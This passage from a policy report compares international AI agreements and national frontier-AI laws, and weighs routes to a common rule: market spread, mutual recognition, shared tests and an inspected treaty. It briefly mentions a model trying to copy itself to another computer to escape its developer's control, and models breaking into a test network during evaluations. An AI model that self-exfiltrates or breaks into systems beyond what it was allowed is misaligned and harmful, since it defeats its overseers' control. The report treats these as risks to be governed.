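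The Dutch list of governments includes the UK but not the US, South Korea or the EU as a body. A Canadian government list from the same week omits the UK as well, according to Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The call is open to new signatories, and the Canadian list was due to be updated, so the UK may have been added later.

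In mid-November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including the UK and South Korea. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories will set up five working groups but impose no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The declaration protects AI technology from rivals and thieves but doesn't address whether the models themselves are safe, though better protection against theft would also help with safety.

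The newest and least demanding text is the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten published on 4 December by the Ditchley Foundation, which runs policy discussions. They followed a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The principles call for human accountability, prudence at the frontier and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The foundation names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but taking part in the discussion did not amount to signing a commitment. It would also be hard to show that a company had broken a principle as general as prudence.

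### China, and its talks with the United States

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration. Its government argues that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance, that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and that groups of countries should not exclude others. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. This position fits China's interests, since China has a vote at the UN but no seat in the G7 or the institute network. The objection to exclusion is also reasonable, because these bodies want to set worldwide expectations without one of the two countries where most of the leading developers are based.

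China and the United States have also discussed AI directly. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two countries held further talks in 2026, before OpenAI proposed international safety standards on 21 September.

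The nuclear statement is narrow, but it shows that the two governments can agree on a specific limit. Agreeing on broader governance is harder. The think tank Brookings saw the meetings of mid-2026 as evidence of a growing divide between them (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

### The UK's plan for the G20 in 2027

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The EU, the UK, the US, South Korea and China are all members, so the G20 is a more useful forum for agreeing on a common rule than the G7 or the Council of Europe. The UK will take over the presidency after the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026 and host the 2027 summit in Manchester.

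Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would use the presidency to seek common principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) gives the proposed agreement a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four aims:

1. People stay in control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong, and can step in.
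2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that the experts in the third aim might work inside the companies. They would see much more there than an outside reviewer can see in a redacted report, but they would need protection from pressure by the companies.

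The AI Security Institute (AISI) is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, describes the practices it considers most urgent and stresses that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. The plan therefore looks more like a declaration supported by technical standards than a treaty.

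The second and third aims are awkward for the UK, which wants other countries to agree on incident reporting and independent checks but whose own law requires neither from frontier developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to seek international agreement first and consider dedicated legislation afterwards. If it legislated first, it could show other countries how such a law works. Ministers can reply that the UK has something else to offer, since few countries have a testing institute as experienced as AISI, and Burnham has made its expertise available to other countries.

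In September the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with possible questions for a hearing, including "Which common international requirements should be mandatory?" (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). It opened a long-term inquiry in October, and its November report included a convention on AI safety among the approaches the government should consider. A convention would be a treaty, which is a much stronger commitment than the Compact appears to be.

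The United States is the most obvious obstacle. Before the Miami summit, a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The G20 works by consensus, so one determined member can keep a proposal out of the final text. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the UK needs the support of both the United States and China. The Compact could avoid the American objection if existing institutes applied the standards, so that no new body was needed. However, China might then object, because it has no seat in the institute network.

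### Who has signed what

A dash marks an empty cell: no signatory among the four governments, no legal force, or no means of checking.

| Instrument | Signatories or participants among the four | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | EU, UK, US, South Korea | – | – |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | EU, UK, US; South Korea as a supporter | – | Developers' voluntary answers, which the OECD publishes but does not verify |
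| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | – (only companies signed) | – | Outsiders can read the published frameworks |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | EU, UK, US | Binds states that ratify, once in force | States report to a conference of the parties |
| Institute network, 2024 | EU, UK, US, South Korea | – | Joint tests of models, but no checks on whether companies keep promises |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | EU, South Korea | – | – |
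| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | UK, US and South Korea as UN members; US voted against the panel's appointment | No duties on developers | – |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | EU, UK, US, South Korea | – | – |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | EU, through the Commission | – | – |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | UK, on the Dutch list | – | – |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | UK, US, South Korea | – | – |
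| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | – | – | – |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | – (not yet agreed) | – | – |

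## Four routes to a common rule

None of these agreements sets a common binding rule for developers in the four jurisdictions. A common rule would probably start from the duties that the jurisdictions' laws and pledges share.

### The common core

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier models, including the EU's code, six US state bills and the Seoul commitments. Under all nine, developers would write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. South Korea's act was not among the nine, and adding it makes the overlap smaller.

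| Duty | EU code | South Korea | California | New York, from 2027 | Voluntary promises in the UK and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Partly; developers file the results of their safety work | Yes, published | Yes, published | Seoul commitments |
| Risk assessment before release | Yes | Yes, but the filing may follow the release | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Seoul commitments |
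| Incident reporting | Within 2 to 15 days | Only in a draft notice | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Hiroshima code |
| Security of model weights | Yes, with a minimum level | No separate duty | Yes, at a level the developer chooses | Yes, at a level the developer chooses | Seoul commitments |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not among the act's duties | Yes | Not in the RAISE Act | A promise by the UK government in the Paris Declaration of November 2026 (also called the Paris Call) |

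Risk assessment is the only one of the five duties that all four laws clearly impose. Laws that use the same word for a duty can still require quite different things.

On security, for example, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that a signatory of the EU's code must at least defend its models against insiders and against outside attackers without state backing. The insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy itself to another computer. California sets no minimum, so a developer whose framework describes modest protection is required to provide only that.

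Rules on outside testing differ in the same way. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where safe, a version with most of its safeguards removed. California requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators but does not require it to use any.

IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* describes the whistleblower protections in the EU and California as significant. The EU relies on a general directive that covers many areas of law. California has special rules for staff who manage catastrophic risks, and its general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute.

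A common rule drawn from this core might be weak. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator", and the history of the American bills supports that description. A duty to build a shutdown switch disappeared after California's governor vetoed the bill containing it. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that California's law is hard to update, and proposes that agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

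A common rule would do less damage if it were a minimum, because Illinois, for example, could keep its yearly audits. Even a weak minimum would help in the UK, where developers have no such duties. The greater danger is political, because a government that has signed a weak agreement can tell voters it has dealt with the problem.

### Spread through the EU's market

A developer that wants European customers has to follow EU law, and may find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In an earlier case, an EU law required new phones to have a USB-C socket from the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023 instead of making a separate European model.

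Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies can't escape the rules by moving.
- Making a separate version for that market is impossible or too expensive.

The EU meets three of these conditions fairly well. It has 450 million consumers, and CSIS finds that its rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. A developer also can't avoid the duties by moving its office, because they apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

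Enforcement is less certain. When the code appeared, *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) said its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The AI Office has since gained its enforcement powers but has not fined a model developer.

The condition about separate versions holds for some duties but not others. A developer is unlikely to train one model for Europe and another for everyone else, so if EU law makes it respect a newspaper's copyright opt-out or run an extra hacking test, users in Texas get the same model. Paperwork is much easier to separate, since the developer can send a detailed report to the AI Office and publish a shorter one in California. It can also delay the European release.

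GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as it says global companies did with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Companies' responses to that regulation varied. Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide, but in 2018 Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which put them beyond the regulation's reach.

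There is little direct evidence that AI developers apply EU duties worldwide. Those that signed the code probably run its tests on the one model they sell everywhere, but most of them already tested their models before the code existed. Others, such as Meta, have not signed the code.

Laws can also spread when other legislatures copy them. South Korea modelled its AI bill on the EU's Act, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023). The finished Korean law, however, has a compute threshold ten times higher and fines too small to trouble a large developer, so it kept more of the Act's structure than its content. California postponed a separate law on labelling AI-made content to August 2026, matching the EU's date for similar rules, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. The EU then proposed delaying its own rules.

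CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities between frontier laws. It points out that President Biden's executive order came before the final AI Act, and that many of the same people worked on several texts. The researcher Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped lead the group that drafted the EU code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. Within the United States, California has been a more obvious model than the EU. IAPP's *The new frontier* uses the term "Sacramento Effect" for how quickly New York rewrote its law to match California's.

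Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that European requirements will spread if following them costs less than preparing separate documents for every country. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer spends €5 million on the European package and can adapt it for four other jurisdictions at €500,000 each, for a total of €7 million. If each of the four required a package that cost €2 million to write from scratch, the total for separate packages would be €13 million, so the developer would use the European one everywhere. But if each required only a €200,000 filing, the total would fall to €5.8 million, and the developer would use the European package only in Europe.

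The effect is therefore weakest where foreign rules are lightest, which is where a common rule would change the most. Christoph also accepts that countries with AI ambitions may prefer their own system even if it costs more. This probably applies to the UK, the US and South Korea.

Under this route, the strictest large market sets the standard, so the common rule is not reduced to the weakest one every government would accept. But people outside the EU have no vote on the rules, and any mistakes in the rules spread with them. A poorly chosen test in the EU's code could become the test that every developer trains its models to pass.

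### Accepting another regulator's work

Governments could keep their own rules and treat compliance with another government's rules as compliance with theirs. When two governments do this for each other, it is called mutual recognition. A government can also do it unilaterally through an equivalence decision, which it can later withdraw.

EU and US regulators do something similar for medicines by accepting each other's factory inspections. They first agreed to this in 1998, but the arrangement never took full effect. They tried again in 2017, and by 2019 the US regulator had found the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries competent. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. Recognition worked because it covered a specific task and each side had first examined the other's inspectors.

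California's SB 53 contains a small example of equivalence for AI. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own rules, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. A developer must tell the office if it wants to use the federal route. It then complies with California's reporting duty as long as it meets the federal standard, and violates California law if it doesn't. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

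The clause lets California accept only rules at least as strict as its own, which addresses the concern that recognition would send developers to the weakest regulator. It can also give legal force to a voluntary federal document, because a developer that chooses to rely on federal guidance can be penalised for ignoring it. But the clause covers only incident reports, and California could not use it to accept a report written for the EU.

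#### A Korean filing in Brussels

Suppose a Korean developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and files its safety results with the ministry in Seoul. The developer then asks the AI Office to accept this filing in place of the model report the EU's code requires. The AI Office would need answers to at least seven questions.

| What the EU would need to know | What the Korean rules provide |
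|---|---|
| Does the filing cover this model? | Yes, if the model also meets the two conditions besides compute |
| Did it arrive by the day of release? | Not necessarily; an earlier draft allowed three months |
| Which risks did the developer examine? | Risks to life, physical safety and fundamental rights |
| How much risk did it accept, and why? | No duty to write this down |
| How did it test the model? | Guidelines suggest methods but do not bind the developer |
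| Has anyone checked the results? | The ministry can investigate, but South Korea's AI Safety Institute can't demand access to the model |
| What happens if the filing is false? | A fine of about €17,000 at most, and only for disobeying an order |

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If those estimates are right, about five in six of the models that the EU presumes to have systemic risk fall below the Korean threshold, so there would be no Korean filing to accept for them.

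The acceptance level causes a different problem. Suppose the Korean developer reports in its filing that the model broke into a test network in 12 of 40 attempts, and describes the remaining risk as acceptable. The AI Office can't object that 30 percent is above an EU limit, because there is no official one. It can only require the developer to state a level, justify it and include a safety margin, as it does with European developers. The Korean developer could do this in a two-page annex.

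The EU could deal with the difference in penalties without persuading South Korea to raise its fines. It could copy the Californian clause and treat a false or incomplete Korean filing as a breach of EU law, punishable by the EU's much larger fines. The AI Office would also need to keep its power to test the model, since no South Korean authority could do that for it.

The EU could reasonably accept much of the South Korean filing if the deadline were earlier and the annex and those two safeguards were added. But the developer would then have written most of a European report. It would be much simpler for South Korea to accept the EU report almost as it stands, since it arrives earlier and covers more. Developers would save the most work by writing one report to the stricter standard and sending it to both the EU and South Korea.

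The AI Act has no procedure for accepting a foreign filing in place of a model developer's duties. But Article 55 lets developers that don't follow the code of practice show compliance by other adequate means, so a Korean company could already submit its Korean filing as part of the evidence.

### Shared tests and technical standards

Governments could instead agree on how to test a model and leave each country to decide what result is acceptable. Chemical regulators have worked this way since 1981. OECD countries accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories use agreed test methods and pass regular inspections. A company can test a pesticide once in South Korea and submit the results in Britain, where officials may still refuse to approve the pesticide. India and Brazil have also joined, though they are not OECD members.

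For AI, this depends on making results comparable, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the attack succeeds at least once is 5 percent with one attempt, 64 percent with 20 and more than 99 percent with 100. An institute that allowed one attempt and an institute that allowed 100 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the attack usually works.

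Christoph therefore proposes agreeing first on the minimum contents of an evaluation report. Each report would identify the model version, the testers' access to the model, their methods for bringing out its abilities, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a European test met its own needs, without commissioning another. Such a report would have answered the AI Office's question about how the Korean developer tested its model, but not its question about how much risk the developer accepted.

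Regulators also need to trust the testers. One existing standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. But Christoph warns that there are few qualified evaluators, and that European standards bodies have worked mainly on high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

#### Park's framework

Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, goes further and proposes a system of regulation based on shared measurement. He calls the system contextual, coherent and commensurable.

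"Contextual" means the rules depend mainly on what an AI system does, not on whether it uses a general-purpose model. Park sorts these tasks by type. Software that ranks job applicants is "allocative", because it shares out a limited number of jobs. Fraud-detection software is "punitive", software that reads medical scans is "cognitive", a self-driving car is "autonomous" and a chatbot is "generative".

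"Coherent" means each type has its own aims. The hiring tool has to be fair and explainable, the car has to be safe, and the scan reader has to be accurate and robust and to protect private data. Park thinks it makes little sense to demand that a self-driving lift be "transparent" just because it contains AI.

"Commensurable" means that international standards turn those aims into numbers that countries can compare. For the hiring tool, Park would start from equal error rates, so that equally qualified people have the same chance of success. If the tool wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified men and 18 percent of qualified women, the gap would be 8 percentage points. South Korea might allow a gap of 5 points and the EU a gap of 2, but both would use the same test. National institutes would run such tests and recognise each other's results.

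The proposal responds to a weakness in current law, which uses words that each country could interpret differently. Park counted 284 uses of "relevant" and 230 of "appropriate" in the 2024 text of the AI Act. Numbers would make it much clearer when two governments agreed on the wording of a rule but not on what it required.

The framework suits the hiring tool better than the model the tool is built on. Park accepted special rules for general-purpose models, such as export controls, on national security grounds. Otherwise he wanted to wait for more evidence, because he thought harm usually arises when people use AI for a task, not while a developer is training it. The incidents of July 2026 are the kind of evidence he was waiting for, because they happened during testing, before any customer had given the models a task.

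#### Early standards and missing members

A standard can also entrench a bad test. Developers may train their models to pass it, and regulators may keep using it after it has stopped measuring anything useful. Christoph proposes standardising the report and leaving the choice of test open. This is sensible because a list of required facts should last longer than any particular hacking exercise. But two well-documented tests might still give results that nobody can compare, so the institutes would also need some common tests, each with an expiry date.

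Joint testing depends on access to the models. According to CSIS, in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The British and Korean institutes could agree on a testing method and still be unable to apply it to an American model if the US government denied them access.

China's absence from the institute network is a smaller obstacle to a standard than to a treaty. Chinese laboratories could use a published method without joining the network, and the network could later admit China's testers on the terms that chemical regulators offered India and Brazil. But a standard creates no duty by itself, so a developer that dislikes its results can decline to publish them unless a law or contract requires it to.

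### A treaty with inspectors

A treaty could require governments to regulate developers and send inspectors to check that they do. Two weapons treaties show why the inspectors matter. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after ratifying it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors to private chemical plants as well as military sites. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Inspection makes cheating harder but does not prevent it, as Syria showed by hiding some of its weapons.

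#### Recent proposals

Proposals for a common rule on AI range from a forum to a near-total ban on frontier training. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments look certain to miss. That November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and would end frontier training as companies now practise it.

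Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. The leaders behind September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models raised the possibility of an international oversight body, but those who signed the Paris Declaration in November were more cautious. In the text published by the Dutch government, they recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, but agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

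Canada wants an international Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups have asked EU leaders to support the idea. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators without a treaty and cannot penalise anyone. A similar board for AI could start quickly and compare incidents across countries, but it could not inspect a developer that refused to cooperate.

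#### What inspectors could verify

Computing power is the easiest thing to check. On chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. With cooling, such a site might draw around 40 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide from the electricity grid. The runs become easier to hide as they get smaller:

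| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 96 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 30,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 300 | 0.4 megawatts |

A 4-megawatt site looks much like an ordinary data centre, and 300 chips would fit in a large room. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ would therefore have to track quite small groups of chips from the factory onwards. This would get harder as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability that takes 30,000 chips this year would take about 5,000 next year. Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from answering customers, which uses the same chips.

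Promises about safety work are even harder to verify. To check that a developer had run its hacking tests, an inspector would need to see the logs and probably repeat some of the tests on the model. Even the EU, which can order this kind of access, has not yet publicly done so. Companies would worry about theft, and governments about spying by foreign inspectors. One answer is to let inspectors work on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Outsiders would have to trust those conclusions, but that is better than relying on the developer's word.

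#### China and the United States

How much China's absence matters depends on the rule. The other countries could start reporting incidents to each other without China, because they would still learn from each other's reports and the burden on their developers would be small. A limit on training could not start without China, because a developer that obeyed it could fall behind a Chinese rival that didn't, and the dangerous model would exist anyway.

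China has not ruled out cooperation. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada met President Xi in November 2026 and, by Canada's account, they agreed to strengthen cooperation (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). The account gives no mechanism or timetable. China and the United States both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so rivals can accept inspections when they fear each other's weapons more than being inspected. It is much less clear that they see frontier AI this way.

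The American position looks harder to change. In September 2026 the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its effort to reach a global pact after the November midterms, hoping that a weakened President Trump would make agreement more likely. But Congress can't negotiate a treaty for him. The president has to submit it, and two-thirds of the Senate must support ratification.

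Other countries could start an AI treaty without the United States. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could similarly keep models off their markets unless an inspector had access to the developer. American companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, even if their government stayed out. But while industry found substitutes for the ozone chemicals, a country that excluded the leading American models might have nothing as good to replace them.

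#### Writing a treaty that can change

Opponents of an early treaty can cite the compute thresholds, which have become less reliable within three years. A treaty that set the wrong threshold would be even harder to correct than a statute, because every member might have to ratify the change.

The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could put lasting duties, such as reporting incidents, in its main text and thresholds and tests in an annex that members update by vote. That would make the treaty more useful but harder for the United States to accept, since other governments could change the rules for American companies without US consent.
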